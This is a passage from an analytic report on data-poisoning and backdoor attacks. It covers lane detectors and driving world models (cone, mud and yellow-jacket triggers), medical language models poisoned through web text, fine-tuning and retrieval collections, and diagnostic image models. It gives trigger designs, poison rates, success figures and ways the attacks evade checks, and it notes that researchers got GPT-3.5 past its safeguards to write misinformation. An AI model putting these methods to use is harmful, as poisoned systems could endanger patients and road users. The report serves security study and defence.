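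Han and colleagues made such pictures from 100 photographs of left-hand bends and 100 of right-hand bends. When cones were in view, the four detectors' average heading errors ranged from 21° to 35°. SCNN and UltraFast made larger errors than with the openly wrong annotations, while LaneATT and PolyLaneNet made somewhat smaller ones.

The attacker has to know how the customer's software shrinks pictures. Han and colleagues looked at 21 open-source lane detectors and found that 20 used one of two standard methods, so an attacker could prepare a version for each. A customer could catch the trick by inspecting the photographs after shrinking them. Han and colleagues say that people rarely do this because shrinking usually happens inside the training software, but a company worried about poisoning could easily start checking.

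### Mud on the road

The two cones have to be in the right place for the attack to work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tested what happens when they aren't, then built an attack called BadLANE to avoid this problem. In their tests, the poisoned model was supposed to shift every lane sideways by 60 pixels. The success rate was the share of lane points that the model placed within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them.

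The attack on the LaneATT detector scored 94% when the cones were placed exactly as in training. The score fell to 55% when Zhang and colleagues moved the cones within the picture, and to 51% when they simulated strong sunlight. At those scores, the attack had probably failed altogether. Two cruder triggers, a white square and a faint overlaid image, scored about 53% on the PolyLaneNet detector under every condition, including the one used in training. When the aim was to make the lanes disappear instead of shift, the same two triggers averaged only 9% and 5% on that detector. The likeliest explanation is that a model that ignores the trigger still scores about 53% on the shifting task because of the way the measure counts points.

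BadLANE replaces the cones with scattered brown pixels that resemble mud and vary in shape and position between poisoned photographs. Zhang and colleagues also varied the simulated light and weather during poisoning. With 10% of the training photographs poisoned, the attack on LaneATT scored between 87% and 94% across all eight changes of position, shape, viewpoint, size, light and weather.

Evasion attacks have also used dirt. Gupta and Passerone describe one in which researchers put specially designed dirty-road patterns in front of an unaltered lane-centring system, which then steered left. Han and colleagues argue that such patterns tend to look odd, unlike ordinary mud or cones, and may work on one road but fail on another.

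Zhang and colleagues also tried BadLANE on a Jetbot, a small open-source robot, driving at 1 km/h along a straight stretch of an indoor model road. They made 20 runs in each of three set-ups: with the camera level, tilted down by 30°, and level under bright light. They counted an attack as successful if the robot left its lane.

| Condition | Camera level | Camera tilted | Bright light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
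| Clean road and lens | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 60 |
| Mud stickers on the road | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 55 of 60 |
| Dirt on the lens | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 49 of 60 |

This experiment is better than a test on photographs because it includes a comparison without the trigger and counts whole drives. Its conditions were still very different from those on a real road. The stickers were the size of A4 paper, which is large for such a small robot. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their own simple control program, which kept the robot between the predicted lanes and used no other information.

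Mud is also a risky choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A test driver on a farm road would come across the trigger by accident and report that the car kept leaving its lane at muddy patches. The pair of cones is harder to set off by chance, but it stops working when somebody moves it.

### Photographs of real cones

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, DBALD, meant to make poisoned photographs more effective and harder to spot. DBALD first calculates which parts of a road scene most affect a lane detector's output. It then uses an image-generating model to add a cone or a patch of mud there, while keeping the lane markings and nearby vehicles intact. Some of the researchers work at Changan, a Chinese carmaker, but the team tested the method on public research models.

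The tests included CULane, a public dataset of crowded city streets that is harder to attack than TuSimple's highways. With mud as the trigger and 10% of the data poisoned, LaneATT scored 74% on the lane-shifting task. With the trigger placed at random, it scored 69%, so choosing the best position added less than 6 points. An attacker who knew little about the victim's model would therefore lose only part of the effect.

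Liao and colleagues then tested the attack on photographs of real objects, without driving a car. They took 100 photographs of cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night, and the success rate dropped to 57%. Simulated rain, blur and obstruction lowered it further, to between 45% and 49%. On 50 photographs of real mud, it was 62%. They attribute the drop for cones to the model not having been trained on pictures from the new sites.

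Liao and colleagues' success rate counts lane points, as BadLANE's does, so 57% doesn't mean that the attack worked on 57 photographs out of 100. They don't report what an unpoisoned model would score on the same photographs. In their simulated tests on CULane, the crude white-square trigger scored 47% with the same detector and task. If much of that comes from points that would have counted anyway, the real cones added little. The pictures they publish do show lanes shifting when a cone is present, so the backdoor works at least some of the time, but how often it works with real objects remains an open question.

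### A cyclist missing from the forecast

To plan a safe path, a self-driving car must also predict what other road users will do. Some newer systems do this with a video world model, a network that predicts the next camera frames from the last few. The planner can use the model's internal representation of the coming scene instead of the predicted frames. This representation is a set of numbers from which the model also generates the frames.

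In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned VaViM, an open-source world model. They used eight-frame front-camera clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The model receives the first four frames of each clip and learns to predict the last four. They edited an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames, changing the rider's size and position from frame to frame to match a real rider's movement. They left the last four frames as recorded, with no rider. Trained on enough of these clips, the model learns to predict that a rider in yellow will disappear within the next few frames.

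The later frames are genuine footage, so they are not false labels in the usual sense. Shuai and colleagues then trained the planning part, VaVAM, on correct driving paths while keeping the poisoned world model fixed. They counted a plan as unsafe if the car would keep moving forward where it should have yielded.

| Model and test | Rider missing from all four predicted frames | Unsafe plan | Both on the same clip |
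|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% of clips poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% of clips poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, some test clips with the rider in only part of the input | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |
| 5% poisoned, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The last column matters most because it shows the effect of the forecast error on the planned path. By division, when the rider vanished from the 5% model's forecast, the plan was unsafe about 93% of the time. The attacker did not alter the data that trained the planner, so a company that carefully checked its driving paths but bought its world model from a supplier would still have the backdoor.

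The unpoisoned model already lost the rider in almost one clip in five, so the poison doesn't account for the whole 92.5%. The backdoor also had some effect without the yellow jacket. The poisoned model lost a rider in blue about a third of the time, which would be dangerous for cyclists in general but would give a tester who didn't know about the yellow jacket some chance of noticing the problem. Shuai and colleagues' ordinary quality measures didn't reveal the backdoor. On clips without a rider, the poisoned model's predicted frames and planned paths scored slightly better than the clean model's.

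It is unclear how many clips the success rates are based on. An appendix lists 28 validation clips with the rider for the 5% model, but 92.5% of 28 isn't a whole number. Shuai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one open-source system, with one front camera and one kind of trigger. They don't claim that the attack would work on other world models, with several sensors, or in a car whose planner reacts to the results of its own driving. The rider was an edited image, and nobody measured collisions.

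### Lidar and models that use language

Researchers have also attacked other parts of the driving software. Liao and colleagues cite *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), which concerns driving models that combine camera images with language. They also cite backdoor attacks from 2022 and 2023 on lidar models that detect objects or classify each point of a scan, and a 2024 attack on a model that predicts the paths of other road users. Adding a second kind of sensor or using a newer kind of model therefore does not rule out a backdoor by itself.

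Using a camera and a lidar together should make the attacker's work harder, though there is more direct evidence about evasion than about poisoning. Gupta and Passerone describe an evasion attack that feeds a lidar false points chosen to agree with what the camera sees. Its inventors tested it on three lidar-only designs and on five models that fuse the two sensors. A poisoner doesn't need to fake the readings from a real cone on the road, since both sensors detect it, but the training data must also contain matching camera and lidar records of it. Pasting a cone into a photograph is therefore not enough. The attacker could stage the scene with real cones and record it with both sensors, but this takes more time and leaves more traces.

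### From one frame to a whole journey

Most of these results are rates per photograph or per clip, while a car processes many frames a second and can combine them. Suppose that a poisoned model errs on 57% of frames, borrowing Liao and colleagues' figure for the sake of the example, and that the errors are independent, like coin tosses. If the car acts on the majority of the last five frames, the chance that it acts on an error is

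10 × 0.57³ × 0.43² + 5 × 0.57⁴ × 0.43 + 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.63

where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five frames are wrong. If the car changes course only when all five frames agree, the chance is 0.57⁵, or about 6%. The same calculation for other rates shows how much depends on the starting figure.

| Frames on which the model errs | Majority of five wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
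| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 57% | 63% | 6% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

Majority voting protects the car when the model is right more often than wrong, but otherwise makes things slightly worse. The stricter rule is safer against the backdoor, but would also delay the car's response to a real bend or obstacle.

Consecutive frames from a real drive aren't independent. At 100 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car moves about 1.4 metres between frames, so five frames in a row show the same cones in the same light from nearly the same angle. If the backdoor works on the first frame, it will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, it works on all five or none, and both rules give 57%. The true figure for the stricter rule should lie between 6% and 57%, but we can't work out where from photographs taken separately.

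The car's movement complicates this further. Han and colleagues' backdoor is active only when the vehicle is at a certain distance from the cones, so at speed it might stay active for a second or less. That can be enough, since a car heading 3° off course at 100 km/h drifts sideways by about 1.5 metres in a second. But as the car turns, the cones move within the image, and the backdoor may switch off in time for the car to correct itself. Zhang and colleagues' robot tests include this feedback, which is one reason they are valuable, but at 1 km/h the robot's camera recorded a hundred times as many frames per metre as a car's would at 100 km/h.

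An evasion experiment suggests that an attacker can influence a car throughout a long drive by constantly adjusting the attack. Sun and colleagues simulated a vehicle that drives in front of the victim with a screen on its back, watches how the victim responds and changes the picture accordingly. This vehicle led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. A fixed trigger, such as two cones left at the roadside, can't adjust, so it is better suited to causing one sudden error than to controlling a journey.

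Even a low failure rate per car makes some failures likely if many cars run the same model. If 100 of them pass the cones and each has an independent 6% chance of failing, about six will fail on average, and the chance that none fails is 0.2%.

### What the experiments leave out

The largest gap is between research models and the ones in commercial cars. Han and colleagues' detectors learned from 3,626 photographs, and a company with a fleet of cars can collect far more. The results for language models suggest that extra data may not weaken a backdoor if the trigger never occurs in it. But footage from a large fleet would include many roadworks, some with a fallen cone next to a standing one. With correct annotations, these scenes would train the model to ignore that trigger. Even in the comparatively small public data that Liao and colleagues used, 129 images contained shapes resembling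 cones. To avoid this problem, an attacker would need a more unusual trigger, which inspectors would notice more easily.

None of the four poisoning experiments gave the vehicle a second source of information that could contradict the poisoned model. Lidar or radar would be a good second source for the vanishing cyclist, because a solid object keeps returning signals even when a camera-based forecast omits it. An emergency brake that relies on those signals and bypasses the planner might well stop the car. It would help less with a misplaced lane, since the lane the car drifts into may be empty until an oncoming vehicle appears.

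A car that has a detailed map and knows its position to within a few centimetres could compare the detected lane with the mapped one and slow down if they disagree. However, maps go out of date at roadworks, where cones are used, so a designer has good reason to let the camera overrule the map when cones are in view. Whether the attack would succeed then depends on each company's own rules, which an experiment on a lane detector alone can't reveal.

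Large companies may also catch the poison before training. Several cars often film the same stretch of road, and an annotation that sends the lane to the left will conflict with the other recordings and with the path the human driver took. Lidar data recorded at the same moment as the photograph of the edited cyclist would show nobody there. An insider with access to all these records could falsify them together, but an outside annotator who receives only photographs could not. Checking single pictures automatically looks less promising. Liao and colleagues asked a general-purpose vision-language model to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned photographs, and it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

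Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. After 50 passes through clean data, BadLANE's success rate fell by 7 percentage points and DBALD's fell from 74% to 64%. Both tests used the model's original training data with the poisoned examples removed. A carmaker's updates would add data from new roads and new cameras, and perhaps change the network design. Any of these changes could weaken the backdoor more than another 50 passes through the original data.

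## Can poisoned text make a medical language model give harmful advice?

Poisoned text can make a medical language model give harmful advice, at least in experiments. An attacker can put false medical text into the data a model is trained on, or into the documents it retrieves while answering. In the best-known experiment on training data, replacing 0.001% of the text with misinformation measurably increased the model's harmful passages about vaccines. The driving experiments used traffic cones and yellow jackets as triggers, but this attack needed no trigger because it was meant to make the model wrong whenever anyone asked about vaccines.

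### False articles in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that developers often use to train language models, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these 60 topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. Most of these mentions are in PubMed papers and abstracts, which a stranger can't easily alter. But many are in Common Crawl, which the paper's supplement classes as vulnerable because it contains web pages of unverified origin.

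Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the misinformation as research articles that contradicted accepted practice. They got past the model's safeguards without developing a systematic method, and 50,000 articles cost them less than $100. That was enough for ten topics in a field at 5,000 articles each, and other topics served as controls. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior researcher works, described one fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The team also showed that invisible code on a web page could hide such an article from human visitors while leaving it for a crawler to collect.

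Alber and colleagues trained their own models, which were much smaller than GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, although NYU Langone's account gives the impression that the misinformation went into those two. They began with one clean and six poisoned models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of a poisoned model's training text. At 0.5%, that is 157 million tokens, about five times the combined length of 50,000 articles, so each article was probably repeated several times during training. Later models had 4 billion parameters, about 105 billion training tokens and far less false text.

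To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as a disease name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. Human reviewers read hundreds of passages from clean and poisoned models and judged whether they could harm a patient. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models wrote more harmful content about both the targeted topics and medical subjects that the attack did not target.

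### Is the 4.8% increase relative or absolute?

For vaccines, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. The full sentence reporting this, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, leaves unclear whether the rise was 4.8 percentage points or 4.8% of the original rate. If a clean model wrote something harmful in 20% of passages, the poisoned model's rate would be 24.8% on the first reading and 21.0% on the second.

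The statistics strongly favour the first reading. Carew, in a summary for physicians, gives the result's P value as 0.038. This is the probability of seeing at least so large a difference by chance if the poison had no effect. Alber and colleagues used one-tailed tests of proportions for related comparisons. If they did the same here, the number of passages they needed from each model was about

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 1.77² / d²

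where p is the average of the two models' harm rates, d is the difference between them, and 1.77 is the test score that corresponds to P = 0.038. The table shows the result for three possible rates in the clean model.

| Harmful passages from the clean model | Passages needed per model if the rise is 4.8 points | Passages needed per model if the rise is 4.8% of the clean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 300 | about 25,000 |
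| 20% | about 470 | about 11,000 |
| 50% | about 680 | about 2,700 |

Since the reviewers read hundreds of passages by hand, the increase is almost certainly absolute. It amounts to about one extra harmful passage in every 21. (TechSpot also reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose, but doesn't explain how that relates to the 4.8%.)

The evidence for the effect is fairly weak. A two-tailed test would double the P value to about 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also doesn't account for chance differences between models trained on identical data. The results at higher doses make it much more believable that false articles cause harmful output, but 0.001% is close to the limit of what this experiment could detect.

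Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and still cost less than $100. They calculated this by keeping the poisoned share of the training data constant. Fewer articles might be enough, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the training data grows. But genuine articles about vaccines are common and contradict the false ones, so the poisoned share may matter more here than it does for backdoors.

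### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. These benchmarks are sets of questions with fixed answers, and many of the questions come from medical exams. The software takes whichever possible answer the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't write any advice.

Most of the questions are unrelated to the attacked topics. Suppose that 13 of the 1,273 test questions in MedQA, one of the five benchmarks, were about vaccines, and that poisoning changed the model's answers to all 13 from right to wrong. The model's score would fall by about one percentage point, less than the sampling error of about 1.4 points. Even a question about vaccines may not include the attacker's false claim among its options. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* notes that these benchmarks test knowledge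 and reasoning but don't explicitly check for misinformation.

Small models probably guess at many exam questions anyway, so poisoning can't lower their scores much. But Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a similar result with a more capable model in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities and compared it with a copy trained on true statements in the same format. On a general benchmark of 14,042 questions, the model trained on false statements scored only 0.31 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. A second pair, trained on statements about the spleen, differed by 0.21 points.

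### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed a four-step check of what a medical model writes, instead of trying to repair the model. The check uses a knowledge graph as its reference. This is a database of facts stored as triplets, each containing two concepts and the relation between them. The team used a graph called BIOS, which other researchers had compiled automatically from PubMed, and reduced it to 416,302 triplets linking 21,706 concepts.

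1. GPT-4 reads a passage and rewrites its medical claims as triplets.
2. A smaller model converts the words of each triplet into numbers that represent their meaning, and the software finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph. "Lung cancer", for example, can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The software looks for the matched triplet in the graph. If the triplet isn't there, the software flags the claim as possible misinformation.
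4. If the original claim was a denial, the software reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph contains no triplet stating that aspirin may treat it.

Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the size of the test as 1,000 random passages. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful ones (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were in fact harmful (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

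F1 = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) ≈ 0.857

The supplement also reports that the check judged 78.1% of all passages correctly. Together, the three figures determine how 1,000 passages split.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 657 | 58 | 715 |
| Harmless passages | 161 | 124 | 285 |

By this calculation, the check flagged 56% of the harmless passages. The precision looks good only because most test passages were harmful. If 10% of an assistant's passages were harmful, then in every 1,000 the check would flag 92 of the 100 harmful passages and about 510 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 15% of its warnings would be right, so a busy doctor would probably soon start ignoring them.

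The check would also miss some misinformation. A triplet linking a drug to a disease doesn't include the dose, so a passage recommending the right drug at ten times the right dose could pass. A passage that omits an important warning could also pass, because it contains no false claim to look up. And because software compiled BIOS from PubMed, a fraudulent paper there could in principle add a false triplet to the graph.

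Alber and colleagues tried three other remedies on their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. However, they tested the first two on the model with 0.001% poison, whose extra harm was barely detectable before any remedy, so even a useful remedy could easily have failed to show a statistically significant effect. As they acknowledge, these models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions and make good use of supplied text.

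### Poisoned fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a medical model on its own examples has far more influence over it than a stranger who posts articles on the web. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, considered an attacker who fine-tunes a model and then distributes it. They used 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of intensive-care patients, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each note, a language model wrote an honest answer and a harmful one on three subjects. The harmful answers advised against COVID-19 vaccination, added ibuprofen and warfarin to the patient's drugs whatever the diagnosis, or recommended unnecessary scans.

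They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the honest answers and another on the harmful ones. The table shows how often each copy made a given recommendation for the test patients, with the copy trained on honest answers listed first.

| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Harmful drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
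| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

These changes are much larger than the one Alber and colleagues found, but the model was also given much more poisoned data, with every training example on the subject poisoned. When Yang, Jin and colleagues mixed honest and harmful examples, the effect grew with the share of harmful ones, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. Souly and colleagues' backdoor in a chat model needed only a few dozen examples, probably because the bad behaviour was tied to a trigger. In Yang, Jin and colleagues' data, the honest and harmful examples contained the same question about similar patients, so they competed directly.

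The poisoned models also generated reasons for their advice, such as that a patient's illness made the vaccine risky. A reader without medical training would find these reasons hard to dismiss. Some of the advice was plainly dangerous, such as recommending ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that poisoning had little effect on benchmark scores. That is true of the scan attack on GPT-4o, but not entirely true of the other two attacks. The model trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on the MedMCQA benchmark, compared with 73.6% for a version trained on clean data. The model trained to recommend the harmful drugs scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, compared with 67.7% for its clean version. These gaps are roughly three to four times their standard errors, so both are probably real. But a hospital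 that bought a poisoned model would have no clean version to compare it with, and neither score would look suspicious. The vaccine advice might not stand out either, because even before any fine-tuning, the largest Llama-2 model recommended the vaccine to only 8% of test patients, while GPT-4 recommended it to all of them.

Rewording the question before passing it to the model made the attack on GPT-4o much less successful, but the attacker can largely prevent this by including reworded questions in the fine-tuning data. Attackers with access to the model's weights may not need fine-tuning examples. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes how they can edit individual medical facts directly.

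### Poisoning what the model consults

Many medical systems search a collection of documents for each question and give the results to the language model along with the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets developers update the system's information without retraining the model, but it also lets anyone who can add to the collection influence the answers.

An attacker who poisons the collection doesn't change the model's weights, so the attack resembles evasion more than data poisoning. A false entry takes effect as soon as the search system includes it, but only on questions for which the system retrieves it. It competes only with other entries on the same subject, not with trillions of tokens of unpoisoned text. The operator also has a better chance of repairing the damage, because deleting a false entry ends its influence, while a false article in the training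 data has already changed the weights. If the system shows its sources, a doctor can also check them.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on collections that pair medical images with written reports. The system takes a new patient's image, finds the most similar image in the collection, and gives the model the attached report. Earlier attackers usually had to know the questions in advance, but Yang, Zheng and colleagues assumed only that the attacker had seen a sample of the collection.

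Chest X-rays look much alike, so the researchers could sort the sample into 40 groups and make one poisoned image for each. They altered each image's pixels slightly so that the search system would place it near the middle of its group, where it would resemble many patients' images. They then had GPT-5 rewrite the attached reports. Models tend to reject obvious errors, so the rewritten reports used the ambiguity of real diagnoses, for instance by calling an acute finding chronic or replacing an immediate scan with a follow-up in six months. The poisoned entries made up less than 1% of each collection.

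Poisoning the collection reduced performance by an average of 8.78% across five models and all the tasks. The table shows three of the GPT-5 results, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The two scores for a poisoned collection come from different search models.

| Task | No collection | Honest collection | Poisoned collection | Only questions that retrieved poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
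| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay chest images | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 and 93.5 | 87.4 |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC chest images | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 and 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Classifying MHIST tissue images | 31.4 | 69.2 | 48.9 and 48.6 | 30.0 |

The attack had almost no effect on the first task but lowered GPT-5's score by about 20 points on the third. Using a poisoned collection was still better on average than using none, because most questions retrieved unpoisoned reports. The last column suggests that GPT-5 followed the false report when it received one, but those questions may also have been harder than the rest. A model must also rely on retrieved reports to benefit from an unpoisoned collection.

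Simple filters for odd images, odd text or reports that didn't match their images hardly reduced the chance of the system retrieving a poisoned entry. Yang, Zheng and colleagues also cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which misleading documents corrupted medical answers in text-only systems. In all these attacks, the attacker has to get an entry into the collection. An attacker could do so fairly easily if the system searches the open web, but would probably need an insider to add one to a hospital's own archive of scans.

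### How much carries over to current medical assistants?

None of these experiments tested a medical assistant in everyday clinical use. Alber and colleagues' models were small even for 2025 and only continued sentences. It isn't clear whether larger models resist poisoning better. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites work by Bowen and colleagues in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned harmful hidden behaviour more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But in Graf and colleagues' tests of planted claims about companies, larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones, and instruction tuning removed most of it.

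A planted claim may also have less influence on a model's decisions than on its direct answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game, a simple program then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's capital was one of four named cities, and picked whichever of eight cities best fit the answers. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. Part of the gap between the direct answers and the game comes from the rules, which let the program correct one wrong answer.

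Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26 points, while its choices of the false capital rose by about 10, because a mixture of true and false answers often led the program to a third city. Some models also answered the direct question correctly and then contributed to a wrong choice. The game doesn't involve medicine, but it suggests that a hospital can't judge how an assistant will use a patient's record just by asking it whether vaccines are safe.

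Choosing sources carefully would keep out most of the false web pages in Alber and colleagues' scenario. But a company that builds its assistant on a general-purpose model inherits whatever web text that model learned from. Well-chosen sources also contain errors. TechSpot points out that PubMed still contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

Review by a clinician is the last safeguard against harmful advice from a poisoned model, but there is little evidence on how well it would work. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model scored 90% on its own. The physicians evidently didn't follow all of the model's good advice, so they might also ignore some harmful advice. But the paper also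 reports that doctors who saw the model's list of possible diagnoses tended to settle on a narrower list of their own, which could be dangerous if an attacker had influenced the model's list.

Reviewers already have many unintentional errors to find. In another study that Artsi and colleagues describe, only 33 of 100 emergency-department summaries written by GPT-4 were free of errors. Newer models may do better. But someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home has no doctor checking the answer.

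## Can diagnostic models trained on hospital data be poisoned?

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that read chest X-rays, skin images and tissue slides, and most of the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary images. The attacker has to alter hospital records or the training itself, and usually also has to get the trigger into a later patient's image. None of the models attacked in these experiments was in use at a hospital.

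### From scanner to training set

A technician takes an X-ray, and the scanner sends it to the hospital's Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS), the database that stores its scans. A radiologist opens the image there and writes a report. Months or years later, a data analyst exports thousands of images with their reports and removes the patients' names. Annotators label each image, or software labels it by searching its report for words such as "pneumonia". Finally, the developer shrinks the images to the size the model accepts and trains the model on them.

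The technician, the radiologist and anyone else who can write to PACS could alter the original record. But a false report or an edited scan might also affect the patient's treatment, and a colleague could notice. The analyst and the annotators are better placed to tamper unnoticed because they work on a copy, so changing a label there leaves the patient's own record correct. A hospital could catch them by comparing the copy with the originals if it kept a link between the two when it removed patients' names.

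Poisoned samples are also easier to find in one hospital's contribution than in a pooled dataset. In Abtahi's example, 50 institutions each contribute 20,000 samples, and 250 of one institution's samples are poisoned. Those 250 make up 0.025% of the pooled data but about 1.2% of that institution's share. Abtahi adds that training a model in-house doesn't remove the danger, because insiders can poison that data too.

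### Backdoors in X-rays and skin images

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, considered an insider who can add images and labels to the training set but can't control the training. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They put a black square of 3 by 3 pixels on 40% of the training images and changed the labels of those images to show only one chosen disease. The model then reported that disease, with at least 90% confidence, in 67% to 99.8% of marked X-rays from patients who didn't have it, depending on the number of passes through the training data. The highest rate for an unpoisoned model was 27%.

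Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, designed a trigger that is harder to see. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). People recognise shapes mainly from the phases. Feng and colleagues left those alone and mixed in some of the amplitudes of an unrelated photograph, using only the broadest waves:

new amplitude = 0.85 × patient's image + 0.15 × trigger photograph

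Feng and colleagues tested this on 25,331 close-up skin images in eight diagnostic classes. The attack was meant to make the model classify a triggered image of a melanoma, for instance, as actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that is much less dangerous. A plain white square had a success rate of 99.9%, slightly higher than the hidden trigger's, so hiding the trigger makes the attack less visible without making it more effective. They also applied the method to CT scans, aiming to make a model outline kidney tumours as healthy kidney.

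A more recent experiment used far less poisoned data. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, put a white square on 1% of a small training set of 4,708 chest X-rays, or about 47 images, and labelled them as normal.

| Images | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean performance, poisoned model | Clean performance, unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
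| Chest X-rays, 14 diseases | 40% | 99.8% | 0.851 | 0.846 |
| Skin images, hidden trigger | 10% | 99.5% | 85.4% | 86.2% |
| Small chest X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 86.6% |

The first row gives clean performance as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The other rows give accuracy.

An insider could plausibly alter 47 images, but hardly the tens of thousands that Nwadike and colleagues altered. Tamang's X-rays, however, measured only 28 by 28 pixels. A square covering the same share of a radiograph 2,000 pixels wide would be more than 200 pixels across, and a radiologist would almost certainly notice it. Nwadike and colleagues' results suggest that a much smaller mark can work, though they altered far more images. None of the three experiments measured the smallest number of altered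 images needed with full-sized scans, so they don't settle Abtahi's claim that a few hundred are enough regardless of the dataset's size.

The researchers also added every trigger by editing image files. An attacker who can edit a patient's scan just before the model reads it could try an evasion attack without poisoning anything. A physical trigger would be more convenient. Technicians already place small lead letters beside the patient to mark left and right, and a letter in an odd position might serve as a trigger, but none of the three experiments tried this.

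Some attackers could add the trigger to images more easily if their aim were fraud. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that practitioners might manipulate a model to obtain payment for diseases their patients don't have. If an insurer used a model to check claims, a dishonest clinic could add the trigger to each image before submitting it.

Models that read written records have the same weakness. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in clinical language models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The models stayed accurate on ordinary records, but a trigger that made them falsely predict survival could delay urgent treatment.

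### Models that match images with text

A hospital with few labelled images can adapt a large model that matches pictures with descriptions. The model converts the image and phrases such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" into lists of numbers, then chooses the phrase whose numbers are most similar to the image's. In prompt learning, the developer adapts the model by tuning only a few extra numbers placed before each class name, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

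*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who does this tuning as a paid service or publishes a tuned prompt for others to download. The attacker tunes the prompt and a faint noise pattern together, then adds the noise and a small patch to any image they want the model to misread. The experiments used 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of them, or one or two per class. The table shows five of the twelve combinations tested.

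| Model and images | Clean accuracy, ordinary prompt | Clean accuracy, poisoned prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
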